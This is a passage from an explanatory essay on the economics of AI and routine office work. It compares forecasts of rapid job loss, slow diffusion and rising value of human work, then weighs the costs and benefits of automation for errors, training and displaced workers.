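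Other economists appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from dividing up work even if one of them is better at all of it. Suppose an AI system writes 100 letters in the time a clerk writes one, and handles ten phone calls in the time the clerk handles one. If computing power is scarce, the firm does best to use the AI for letters and the clerk for calls. But it won't pay the clerk more than the AI would cost for the same calls. If the AI could handle an hour's worth of the clerk's calls for $2, the clerk can earn at most $2 an hour. People can therefore keep a comparative advantage in some work and still not earn a living wage from it. Amodei adds that if AI becomes thousands of times more productive than people, even the small amount of time and effort needed to deal with a person could outweigh the gain.

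Physical work and jobs that benefit from a human touch might employ more people. Amodei doubts that they could make up for most of the losses, though he is less sure about the second kind. Fortune (2025) reports that researchers at his company expect robotics to lag behind office automation, which would preserve manual jobs for longer. The researchers still foresee a "pretty terrible decade" for people.

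### Amodei's commercial interest

Amodei sells the technology whose effects he is predicting. To critics, a warning that AI can replace office workers is also an advertisement to their employers, and he gave the May 2025 interview after a day on stage promoting Anthropic's new models. When critics accuse him of hype, he tells them to ask themselves, "Well, what if they're right?" That possibility is a reason to prepare, but it doesn't make the forecast more probable. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, considers the January essay partly marketing, though not insincere.

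Defenders point out that such warnings also invite taxes and regulation. In the same interview, Amodei suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from each use of a model, and said it was "not in my economic interest". Suggesting a tax costs a company much less than paying it would, but a company that only wanted customers would have little reason to bring it up.

People also suspect Amodei's motives when he is reassuring. Lichtenberg suggested that in May 2026 he had either changed his mind on the evidence or found talk of a bloodbath too politically damaging. In June 2026 the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that Business Insider had linked the softer tone of several AI chiefs to their companies' plans to go public. If commercial interest can explain both the alarm and the reassurance, it is a poor guide to which is right. The argument for fast and large job losses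 also doesn't depend on Amodei. Korinek had already made large parts of it in 2023 as an academic, although the Anthropic Institute has since published his work.

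## The forecast of slow change that leaves most jobs in place

Another group of economists and computer scientists, whom Tawil calls "the patient", expects AI to spread through offices over decades, changing most jobs without eliminating them. Some of them doubt that models will keep improving at the present rate, but their best arguments don't depend on that doubt. They argue that organisations change slowly, that jobs are hard to split into separate tasks, and that much automation saves less money than people expect.

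### From a capable model to a reorganised office

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the best-known version of this view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the economy over decades. They distinguish four stages: researchers develop a capability, companies build products on it, early users adopt the products, and organisations and laws adapt. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives language models as an example of a capability, an AI code editor as a product, and people making simple apps for themselves as early adoption.

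These stages move at different speeds. A laboratory can release a better model every few months, but a product also has to be reliable, which takes testing and fixing. Narayanan and Kapoor found in their own tests that nearly two years of rapid progress in capability had brought only modest gains in reliability. Adoption depends on how quickly people learn new habits. Adaptation is slowest because it means changing who does what and who is responsible for mistakes.

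A conversation about the essay published by O'Reilly uses the electrification of factories to show why adaptation takes so long. Owners who swapped a central steam engine for one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the flow of work. By this analogy, an insurer that gives its clerks a chatbot and changes nothing else would gain little.

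Reorganisation also distorts the statistics. Syverson's *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Economic Innovation Group, 2026) describes a "J-curve". When a firm pays staff to redesign a department, its accounts record their wages as a cost but don't record the better department as an investment. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, and with earlier technologies the low phase could last well over a decade. American output per hour has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, up from 1.5 percent in the 2010s, but the acceleration began when investment in AI was still small. The figures therefore don't yet show how much AI is affecting productivity, and because of the J-curve, even slow growth wouldn't prove that the effect was small.

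Software is a better test, because programmers adopted AI early and face few regulatory barriers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, divide the work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something the team can vouch for. They cite research on 100,000 developers in which AI agents raised lines of code eightfold but software releases by only 30 percent. The gap is large enough to suggest that the time people take to decide and check now limits the pace, even though lines of code are a poor measure of useful work because agents can write more than a task needs. The argument applies less well to a clerk who follows a set procedure, because somebody else has already made most of the decisions.

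### Why jobs are hard to take apart

Garicano, Li and Wu make a related argument about jobs in their 2026 book *Messy Jobs*. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (2026), their working paper behind the book, models a job with two tasks. AI can either help a worker who still does both, or take over one task and leave the worker with the other. The result depends on whether separating the tasks is cheap (a weak bundle) or expensive (a strong bundle).

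Suppose a clerk spends 30 minutes on a claim, including 12 minutes reading the documents. If AI does the reading and the clerk can take over from its summary in two minutes, the firm saves ten minutes per claim. If the AI reads just as well but the clerk has to spend ten minutes rereading the file to feel confident enough to decide, the firm saves only two minutes and may as well leave the whole claim with one person.

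Garicano describes three things that strengthen a bundle of tasks in *The task is not the job*, an essay in his newsletter Silicon Continent. One is unpredictable demand, as when a routine call about a bill turns into a dispute and nobody could have known in advance that it would. Wu spent time with a customer service firm in Hangzhou that had used its own specialised model for two years and still needed human agents. A manager there said that splitting off the routine part would mean constant switching between AI and people. Bundles are also stronger when doing one task makes a person better at another, and when it is hard to tell who caused an error in joint work.

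Radiology has all three features. A scan ordered for one problem may reveal another. A radiologist who has spoken to the patient and read the record interprets the image better than one who sees only the image. Somebody also has to take legal responsibility for the report, even if software drafted part of it.

Hinton's 2016 forecast was much more accurate about the software than about radiologists' jobs. Chicago Booth Review reports that hundreds of AI imaging products have US clearance, yet the American College of Radiology calls the shortage of radiologists a "crisis", and some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month. According to Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), radiology is among the best-paid medical specialties and is hiring at record levels. But an ageing population needs more scans, so the case can't show how many radiologists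 hospitals would want if demand for scans had stayed the same. Radiologists also have medical licences and years of scarce training, which few office clerks have.

Travel agents had a much weaker bundle. Customers could easily search for and book flights without an agent, and employment is now more than 60 percent below its peak in the dot-com years. The agents who remain plan complicated or expensive trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025.

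The same division exists in accounting. The US government projects that the number of accountants and auditors will grow by 5 percent over the decade to 2034, while the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks will fall by 6 percent. An accountant applies tax law to a particular client and signs the audit, whereas a bookkeeping clerk records transactions and reconciles ledgers, tasks that a firm can separate from other work much more easily. The argument of *Messy Jobs* therefore implies that a good deal of routine office work is at risk, although people often cite it as reassurance about office work in general.

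Freelance work offers an early test because clients often buy one task at a time. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, compared what people do in ChatGPT with what clients request on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. In 43 of 63 categories, work that was more prominent in ChatGPT than it had been on Upwork lost share on Upwork, and work that was less prominent gained share. Content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall. AI-related posts combined tasks that clients had rarely requested together before, and their fixed-price budgets were about 52 percent higher than those of comparable posts. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in the subject, and the comparison doesn't establish that AI caused the changes. Still, the results are roughly what one would expect if AI removes separable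 tasks and people sell new combinations of the rest.

Bundles can also weaken, and Garicano considers this a greater threat to workers than automation itself. If hand-offs became easier, he argues, AI could take over more tasks and leave people with "shells of jobs", in the words of the summary of his talk. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models AI that can perform several steps in a row, so that the worker needs only enough skill to check the end result. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that a strong bundle can protect the most expert job while the less expert role that used to perform the automated task disappears. For example, a lawyer who drafts contracts with AI may keep the whole case and no longer need the paralegal who wrote the drafts.

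### Acemoglu's estimate of the productivity gain

Daron Acemoglu argues for slow change in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) by estimating how much AI will add over ten years to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which implies that if AI works by making tasks cheaper, the gain to the whole economy is roughly the share of tasks affected times the average cost saving on them.

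He starts from exposure scores, which imply that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by their economic value. Not all of those tasks would be worth automating, so he assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of them within the decade, a figure from research on computer vision. That leaves 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6 percent of all tasks.

For the saving, he averages two early experiments, one on writing and one in customer service, and gets 27 percent of labour costs. Labour accounts for a little over half of the cost of the affected tasks, about 53.5 percent, so the total cost falls by 0.27 × 0.535, or 14.4 percent. The gain in productivity is then

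0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent over ten years.

Acemoglu lowers this further because the experiments used fairly easy tasks, with clear instructions and a recognisable right answer. His final estimate is about 0.55 percent over the decade, or less than 0.06 percent a year. He still stood by it in June 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). Including the extra investment AI brings, he expects GDP to be 1 to 1.5 percent higher.

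The result of the multiplication is very sensitive to the inputs, and the experiments behind the 27 percent used models from 2023 or earlier. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) puts the average time saved at about 80 percent, for tasks that would take a person around 90 minutes. That figure is probably high, because Claude made the estimate itself and people chose which tasks to bring to it. The table starts with Acemoglu's inputs before his adjustment for hard tasks and changes one input at a time. The 50 and 40 percent figures are illustrative.

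| Tasks exposed | Share worth automating | Labour cost saved | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 23% | 80% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 50% | 80% | 4.3% |
| 40% | 50% | 80% | 8.6% |

Published updates also give higher estimates than Acemoglu's. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses his framework with newer inputs and projects that AI will raise productivity by 1.5 percent by 2035. Aghion and Bunel's *AI and Growth* (2024) reinterprets the evidence behind his inputs and gives a median estimate of about 0.7 percentage points of additional productivity growth a year, more than ten times his figure. The OECD paper *Miracle or Myth?*, which accounts for adoption rates, estimates 0.25 to 0.6 points a year.

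Anthropic's estimate of an 80 percent saving per task implied a gain of 1.8 percentage points a year, but in labour productivity, which also rises when workers get more equipment. The company roughly halved that forecast after accounting for how often Claude fails, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Acemoglu's number now looks too low, mainly because the saving per task has grown. His figure for the share of tasks worth automating is harder to update because it never described language models.

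Even the higher estimates are compatible with gradual change in employment. According to Syverson, earlier technologies of this kind raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two, and the economy easily absorbed the effects on total employment. He thinks 5 to 10 points a year might be more than it could absorb. Acemoglu says enormous gains from automation would require something close to AGI, which he doesn't expect soon.

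But a small productivity gain doesn't guarantee small job losses. Acemoglu himself describes "so-so automation," which displaces workers while saving little money. Office and administrative jobs make up about 12 percent of American employment, so if all of the 4.6 percent of tasks in his estimate were in those jobs, they would lose more than a third of their work. That is an extreme case, but it shows how a change with little effect on GDP could eliminate much of the work in one group of occupations.

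### What better models would and would not change

People who expect faster change reply that past delays came partly from unreliable tools. As Tawil notes, a model that is right 99 percent of the time may still leave a person checking all of its work. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they need less checking because they can run tests and correct many of their own mistakes. Unlike the electric motors installed in factories, agents can also do some of the reorganising, for instance by writing the software that connects an insurer's old programs.

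Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will still decide what to build and be accountable for it, however good the models become. They argue that if AI can make a decision, people will move on to harder ones. This is plausible for software, which can keep growing more complex, but a claims office may not have enough harder decisions for all its clerks. For routine work in which mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot, a forecast of "decades" now seems too slow. Several other obstacles don't depend on how capable the models are.

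Liability is one reason to expect slow change. A court can hold an accountant responsible for a false audit, and a firm can dismiss a manager after a disaster, but nobody can sue or meaningfully punish an AI agent, so some person or company has to answer for what it does. This protects people who sign documents more than people who prepare them, because an employer already answers for its clerks' mistakes and could choose to answer for its software's. Licensing rules in medicine, law and finance also limit which tasks AI may legally perform, and legislators would have to change them to allow more, but most clerical jobs require no licence.

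Better models could learn some tacit knowledge from records and corrections, but they wouldn't stop people from keeping some of what they know to themselves. Garicano points out that sharing knowledge can mean giving up bargaining power, so people share it with those they trust. A department head may tell a colleague of ten years which part of the budget is padding, but would be foolish to tell the company's AI system.

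Some customers will also want to deal with a person even when AI does the job well. A widow calling about her husband's life insurance may care a lot whether a person answers the phone, but she is unlikely to mind if software enters the policy number.

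## The forecast that AI will make human work more valuable

Tawil's third camp, "the excited", expects AI to create more work for people than it takes away. The camp includes market optimists, many of them technology investors, who think cheaper output will raise demand and create jobs without government help. It also includes conditional optimists, such as the economist David Autor, who think AI could let people with less training do expert work if companies design and adopt it for that purpose.

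### The market optimists

Marc Andreessen is the best-known market optimist. His venture capital firm, a16z, invests in AI companies, so he has a financial interest in the forecast. His argument, as reported by Fortune (2023), relies on the productivity effect: cheaper output leaves customers with more to spend, and new industries hire the people who lost their old jobs. If AI takes over the new jobs too, he expects the cycle to repeat. He concludes that "technology doesn't destroy jobs and never will". Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, argues similarly in its *What Everyone Is Getting Wrong About AI And Jobs* that demand for human judgment grows as tasks get cheaper.

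George (2026), an investor at Andreessen's firm, gives the fullest recent version of this forecast in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy*. He accuses pessimists of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work, so that whatever machines do is lost to people. The share of American workers who farmed fell from about a third in the early twentieth century to about 2 percent in 2017, but those who no longer farmed did not stay unemployed. He says the United States lost about a million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts after spreadsheets arrived.

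These figures are good evidence against permanent mass unemployment after past inventions, but they show little about how the bookkeepers fared. Autor and Thompson observe that new kinds of expertise typically benefit different people from those whose expertise has become obsolete. George also writes that travel agents who lost their jobs found work elsewhere. His evidence is that the share of Americans in work, adjusted for ageing, is about the same as in 2000, but there were far too few travel agents for what happened to them to affect that share.

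Work pays well when few people can do it, so the effect of AI on pay depends on how scarce the remaining skills are. An a16z essay on why air conditioners are cheap and repairing them is expensive argues that the part of a job only a person can do will "command a wildly high wage", but needing a person isn't enough to make a job pay well. Acemoglu and colleagues compare school crossing guards, who typically earn around $40,000 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earn about $145,000. Both jobs need a person and both prevent deaths, but almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard in three days.

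### Autor and Thompson's model of expertise

Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* (2025) models this idea. It assumes that an expert can do a beginner's tasks but not the other way round, and that each worker must do all the tasks in their job that haven't been automated. Automation then affects pay by changing both how many tasks are left and how difficult they are.

Suppose an accounting clerk and an inventory clerk each split their time equally between an easy task and a hard one, with difficulty scored from 1 to 10. The scores are invented.

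| | Easy task | Hard task | Average difficulty before | Task automated | Difficulty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerk | Entering transactions (2) | Tracing discrepancies (6) | 4 | Entering transactions | 6 |
| Inventory clerk | Counting stock (1) | Working out prices (5) | 3 | Working out prices | 1 |

Software takes over half of each job, so both jobs would score the same on a measure of exposure. But the accounting clerk now spends all day on discrepancies. Someone who was fast at data entry but only passable at tracing errors could hold the old job and may not get the new one. Fewer people qualify, and those who do can ask for higher pay. Almost anybody can now do the inventory clerk's job, so more people enter it and pay falls.

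Autor and Thompson's estimates for the two real occupations, with hourly pay adjusted for inflation, fit the prediction.

| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Inventory clerks started out better paid than accounting clerks but ended up earning about a third less. Still, human work can become more valuable per person while the occupation as a whole earns less. The accounting clerks' raise did not quite make up for the lost jobs, and the number of jobs multiplied by hourly pay was about 5 percent lower in 2018 than in 1980.

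Neither occupation tests the model well. It assumes that demand for an occupation's output is elastic, but Autor and Thompson accept that accounting clerks may have lost jobs simply because firms needed only so much bookkeeping. Growth in online retail also created a lot of warehouse work, which probably explains part of the rise in inventory jobs.

Broader evidence comes from Autor and Thompson, who compared official task descriptions for 303 American occupations from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks each had lost or gained. They treated rare, specialised vocabulary as a sign that a task needed expertise. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by about 18 percent. Employment tended to move in the opposite direction from required expertise. These correlations support the mechanism, but they come from four decades in which computers mostly followed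 explicit rules, so they don't show which tasks AI will remove.

The model's predictions for routine office work are less favorable than the label "optimist" suggests. Autor and Thompson find that in basic clerical and record-keeping jobs, the routine tasks were often the ones that required the most expertise, so automating them lowered pay. A claims clerk's job would become more expert if AI read the documents and the clerk decided the difficult claims, but less expert if AI decided the claims and the clerk opened the post and calmed angry callers. The same tool can also have opposite effects within one occupation. Autor and Thompson expect AI that writes basic code to raise the pay of senior programmers, for whom such code is a chore, and to lower the pay of junior ones, for whom it is the main marketable skill.

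### Helping less-trained people do expert work

Autor hopes AI will open well-paid work to more people without making that work worthless. Quartz reports that he thinks AI, along with training, could let workers make higher-stakes decisions that only a small group of experts make now. For example, a nurse practitioner with a good diagnostic tool could take on some of a doctor's work, and a paralegal some of a lawyer's. Tawil quotes Autor's caution that this is "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible."

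Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson call such tools "expertise-leveling" and say they create losers as well as winners. A paralegal who can draft a contract gains, while the lawyer who used to charge for it may lose. In taxi driving, ride-hailing apps removed the need to know a city's streets, and many more people became drivers. Between 2000 and 2018, average earnings of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67 to 55 percent of the average for all workers, according to Acemoglu and colleagues. The paralegal's gain will last only if the new work still requires skill that most people lack.

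Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, doubts that companies left to themselves will build enough tools that help workers rather than replace them. His 2022 essay *The Turing Trap* takes its name from Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Workers lose bargaining power when a machine that imitates them can replace them, but they keep a claim on what is produced if the machine helps them do what they couldn't do alone. Brynjolfsson thinks too many people have reasons to prefer imitation. Matching a human gives researchers a clear target, and managers find it easier to replace a clerk with a machine than to invent a new service that clerks and machines could provide together. Tax law also favours equipment over wages. The trap is that workers who lose their economic power also lose the political power to change course.

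Building AI to imitate people also limits what society gains. Autor and Thompson repeat Brynjolfsson's point that the ancient Greeks could have automated everything they did and still had no penicillin or aeroplanes.

Acemoglu and colleagues add another motive for automation, which is to avoid sharing the firm's earnings with workers who are paid more than they could get elsewhere, perhaps because they have a union or know things the firm depends on. Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour, her next-best job would pay $20, and software can do her work for $25. The firm saves $5 an hour by replacing her. But the software uses $25 of resources to free an hour of labour worth only $20 in its next use, so total output falls by $5.

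### Proposals to steer AI, and the case against them

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson make nine proposals to correct these incentives. The broadest would tax hiring and training at the same rate as software and equipment. They also want legal protection for workers whose expertise is used by their employers to train AI, since few people would willingly train their own replacement. Another proposal would give workers a say in how firms use AI.

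Other proposals use government money. Public insurance programmes pay for 43 percent of American health spending, so they could favour tools that let nurses and other staff do more. Research grants and prizes could fund AI designed to work with people, but the government would need more AI expertise to do this. Another proposal is to strengthen antitrust enforcement, so that start-ups have an alternative to selling automation to a few dominant firms. The last is to loosen licensing rules, so that people with better tools can legally do more.

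The economist Joshua Gans objects that nobody can reliably tell which technologies favour workers. He argues that the goals of spreading expertise and raising its value conflict, because scarcity is part of what makes expertise valuable. Teaching everyone to read also reduced the premium that literate people earned, but schools aren't considered anti-worker for that reason. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) adds that a technology's effects depend on millions of business decisions that the federal government can't plan.

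Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson's examples partly support Gans's argument. One is a search tool that helps American patent examiners find earlier inventions. They call it pro-worker "tentatively", because it might let examiners make deeper comparisons or might just save labour. They also guess that an assistant for cleaners with disabilities uses much the same technology as Amazon's app for monitoring its delivery drivers. If the difference is the employer's intention, a grant to the developer can't ensure that the technology is pro-worker.

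This criticism applies less to the tax proposal. A government that taxes a clerk's wages more heavily than the software that could replace her is already encouraging automation, and it can equalize the taxes without predicting anything about a particular tool. Equal taxes wouldn't guarantee helpful AI, but they would remove one reason to automate work that a person could do at lower cost to society.

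### Limited demand and the supply of expertise

Both optimistic arguments are weaker where lower prices barely increase demand, as is probably true of claims handling and payroll. Autor thinks demand for health care, education and computer code is almost limitless, but Tawil doubts that firms would sue each other twice as often if lawyers charged half as much.

George concedes that demand for some goods is limited, since a household can use only so many cars. He replies that demand for thinking as a whole is nowhere near its limit, with robotics, space and biotechnology still to develop. That may well be right for the economy as a whole, but an insurer doesn't need more claims decisions because biologists need more ideas, so the claims clerk would still have to find a different job. Tawil notes that the money saved through automation may go to therapists, builders and hotel staff, whose work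 is hard to automate. Those alarmed by automation answer that AI companies and their customers may instead spend much of it on automating more work.

A more serious problem for the conditional forecast is that AI might supply the expertise itself. Experiments have found that a tool that coaches new customer service agents makes them more useful, but this benefit would end once the tool could handle calls alone. In chess, teams of a person and a computer briefly beat both people and computers playing alone, until human help no longer improved the computers' play. Autor and Thompson think customer service may be following the same pattern.

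Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson reply that a machine working alone must be almost flawless, while a tool that assists a person, such as a stethoscope, can be useful despite many faults. This argument is convincing for surgery or a large lawsuit, but weaker for routine work in which mistakes do little harm, such as writing a letter to confirm a change of address. Autor and Thompson also reply that people will develop new kinds of expertise, as they have after earlier inventions. They are "highly confident" that most adults will still work in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but much less sure about 2040 and 2050. They take seriously the possibility that human labour will lose all its scarcity value.

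### Where the three forecasts disagree

Much of the argument between the three camps comes down to questions of fact. Their typical answers, simplified from Tawil's account, are as follows.

| Question | Fast, large losses | Slow change | More valuable human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon will AI do whole office jobs reliably? | Within five to ten years | In more than ten years | Opinions vary |
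| Will saved time reduce the number of workers? | Yes, because employers will prefer AI | Gradually, as many workers move to supervising AI | Often not, because cheaper output raises demand |
| How fast will new work appear? | Too slowly to replace lost jobs | At a moderate pace, with decades to adjust | Faster than old work disappears |

A forecaster could be right that AI will become highly reliable and still be wrong about employment, which could boom if new work appears quickly.

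National statistics may not settle the question soon. Korinek and colleagues model scenarios for the American economy under different assumptions about the speed of AI, the share of its use that automates work, and the number of new tasks it creates. By 2030, AI raises GDP by 1.6 percent in the mildest scenario and 32 percent in the most extreme, but almost all of the difference appears after 2027, so the weak effects in the figures so far are consistent with both scenarios. Tests of AI on complete jobs and the staffing decisions of firms that adopted it first can provide earlier evidence on the individual assumptions.

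## Should routine office work be automated? The arguments on each side

The three forecasts don't settle whether automating routine office work is a good idea. Someone who expects large job losses can still be glad to see the end of data entry. Hardly anyone in the debate argues that automation is wrong in itself. Acemoglu and colleagues, who want governments to steer AI towards helping workers, write that automation "is not immoral or intrinsically undesirable". One of their examples is measuring blood sugar, which used to take a good deal of expertise and now takes almost no effort. The disagreement is over whether cheaper and faster office work justifies the harm to the people who do that work now, or who would have learned a profession by doing it.

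### Which tasks workers want to hand over

The most direct argument for automation is that routine work is tedious and the people who do it would rather do something else. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues at Stanford (2025) asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations which tasks they wanted to hand over to AI. The survey ran from January to May 2025 and covered 844 tasks that people can do on a computer. Workers rated only tasks they knew from their own jobs. They first considered how much they enjoyed a task and whether they worried about losing their job, then rated how much they would want an AI system to do the task for them completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

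The average rating was above 3 for 46.1 percent of the tasks. Few tasks drew a strong response either way, with about 7 percent averaging 4 or more and 6 percent averaging 2 or less. Workers who rated a task at least 3 chose their reasons from a list. They said that automation would free their time for high-value work in 69 percent of these responses, that the task was repetitive in 47 percent, and that it was stressful in 26 percent. In arts, design and media, where many people wanted to keep the creative work for themselves, only 17 percent of tasks averaged above 3.

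Ratings vary widely around these averages, even among people who do the same task. After Shao and colleagues adjusted for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, the task accounted for only about 5 percent of the remaining variation. One payroll clerk may want to automate timesheets that another would rather keep doing. The survey also provides little evidence on routine office work, because it included only ten data entry keyers, ten payroll clerks and ten medical secretaries. The researchers recruited people online, so respondents may be more comfortable with AI than the average clerk.

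A bigger problem for the argument is that workers can want to give up a task without wanting to give up their job. Their most popular reason for automating tasks, more time for high-value work, holds only if the employer keeps paying them to do that work. Claims clerks could use the time to phone policyholders whose cases are doubtful, but once they have called everybody, the insurer has a reason to employ fewer clerks. Defenders of automation can answer that these workers had just considered their job security and still favoured automating almost half of the tasks. That is a fair answer, though the workers were less keen to automate tasks when they worried more about their jobs. For 47.5 percent of tasks, they also wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary.

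### Speed, mistakes and who answers for them

The speed of office work also affects the people who depend on it. A late payment can leave a small supplier short of cash, and a late benefits decision can leave a family unable to pay the rent. For example, if a benefits office receives 1,000 applications a week and has enough staff to decide 950, 2,600 people will be waiting after a year. If AI let the same staff decide 10 percent more, or 1,045 a week, the office would clear the queue in a little over a year.

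The case for automation is unusually strong when an office has a backlog, because there is already work waiting for everyone whose time is freed. But this depends on the office keeping its staff, and a government short of money could instead cut one job in eleven and let the backlog grow as before. Faster decisions are also worth much less if more of them are wrong.

The number of extra mistakes worth accepting depends on what they cost the company. Suppose a company handles 1,000 invoices a month. A clerk takes six minutes to process each one by hand, and 1 percent end up with errors, such as a supplier being paid twice, that take two hours each to fix. With AI, the clerk spends one minute reviewing each invoice, and 2 percent end up with errors the clerk misses.

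| | By hand | With AI and a one-minute review |
|---|---|---|
| Handling time | 100 hours | 16.7 hours |
| Errors | 10 | 20 |
| Time to fix them | 20 hours | 40 hours |
| Total | 120 hours | 56.7 hours |

The AI system doubles the number of errors but still saves more than half of the time. It would stop saving time only if it made about 52 errors, or errors on roughly 5.2 percent of the invoices, which would take 103.3 hours to fix.

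That margin is wide because a wrong invoice takes little time to fix. In the example, AI saves 83.3 hours of handling but makes ten more errors, so it would stop saving time if each error took more than 8.3 hours to fix. A wrongly refused disability benefit could easily take the applicant and the office longer than that. Some mistakes are also much easier to notice than others. Acemoglu and colleagues mention an AI-powered vending machine that customers talked into giving away PlayStations. Somebody was bound to notice that sooner than a wrong digit in a bank account number.

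The company's mistakes may also take up its suppliers' time. If the supplier spends one of the two hours per error chasing the payment, the company counts only 110 hours by hand. With AI it counts 16.7 hours plus one for each error, so the system saves the company time up to an error rate of about 9.3 percent. Between 5.2 and 9.3 percent, however, suppliers lose more time than the company saves.

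Responsibility can become unclear inside the company too. A clerk who reviews one invoice a minute gets through 480 in an eight-hour day, nearly all of them correct. She will miss some errors and be the easiest person to blame, even though a manager set the pace and another company built the model. People outside the company can struggle to find anyone who will admit a mistake and correct it. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used a simple formula rather than AI, estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income. It wrongly told many of them that they owed the government money and left them to prove otherwise. The government later repaid or cancelled the debts.

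Offices without AI also lose track of who made a mistake, especially when several people have handled a file. Software can record every step, and an organisation can check a random sample of the software's decisions and publish the error rate. Automation could therefore make responsibility clearer, provided that somebody reads the records and the people affected can reach an official who can overrule the system.

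### How beginners learn

Many people learn a profession by first doing its routine work. Employers are reluctant to pay for training in general skills because a rival can hire the worker afterwards. Economists call this the poaching problem and associate it with Gary Becker. *The AI Becker problem*, by Garicano in Silicon Continent, explains how junior work helps firms avoid it. A law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, so the associate's dull work in effect covers the cost of the training. If AI can review the contracts, the firm has less reason to hire the associate.

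Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, model when this bargain survives. They compare the output of a fully trained worker with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the trained worker produces more than about 2.72 times as much (the mathematical constant e), training a junior is at least as profitable as it was before AI. For example, if the novice produces $50 of value an hour, the trained worker has to produce about $136. Below that threshold, seniors have less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could make the whole career unviable.

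Better AI raises the level at which a novice starts to be useful, which lowers the ratio, but it may also make experts more productive, which raises it. Rayo told Kellogg Insight (2026) that this is "a race between the two". The threshold comes from the model's assumptions, so the exact number matters less than the comparison between professions. A leading litigator probably produces many times as much value as a beginner who can barely improve on AI. An experienced bookkeeper's advantage is likely to be smaller, which would put careers in routine office work at more risk than careers in law.

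A second model shows how beginners could learn less even if all of them find jobs. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) assumes that novices pick up tacit knowledge by working alongside an expert and become as skilled as that expert. Suppose the best insurance lawyer in a city supervises four juniors, and AI takes over half of their work. She keeps two, and the other two go to a mediocre lawyer who could not get juniors before. All four have jobs, and the city gets more legal work done. But in the next generation, only two lawyers know what the best one knew, and the other two pass on worse habits. In Ide's model, automating novices' work raises output immediately but can slow growth and make people worse off in the long run.

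In principle the two juniors could pay to stay with the better lawyer, since what they learned would be worth a lot to them later. But they have no savings, and no bank will accept future expertise as security for a loan. The most they can offer is to work for free, and AI has just made their work less valuable.

Ide also describes how the same technology could help beginners. If AI cuts the time an expert spends supervising each piece of work, she can take on more work and more juniors. The lawyer might then run three cases with two juniors each and teach six people instead of four. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic version better, but says there is little direct evidence on who ends up learning from whom. Whether AI has already reduced the hiring of juniors is a separate, disputed question.

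The best reply to the training argument is that data entry is a poor way to teach anyone. A trainee accountant may learn what a suspicious invoice looks like from the first few hundred and very little from the next ten thousand. AI could also provide better practice. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine an assistant that would generate realistic faults for aircraft mechanics to diagnose, much as a flight simulator does for pilots. This reply works well for skills that can be taught through exercises with a right answer, but less well for tacit knowledge, such as how to tell a worried client that the claim will fail, which a trainee learns by watching a good manager do it. The training argument also gives no reason to keep routine work in the many clerical jobs that never led to a profession.

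### The lasting cost of losing a job

People who lose a job they have held for years usually earn less for a long time afterwards. The classic evidence is *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), a study of people in Pennsylvania who left shrinking or closing firms between 1980 and 1986 after at least six years there. It compares the change in their earnings over time with the change for people who kept the same employer throughout, a method called difference-in-differences. The table shows average annual earnings, in 1987 dollars, for workers who lost their jobs at the end of 1981.

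| | Lost their jobs | Kept their jobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–79 | $21,868 | $24,672 | $2,804 |
| 1982 | $15,669 | $24,748 | $9,079 |
| 1986 | $19,759 | $27,767 | $8,008 |

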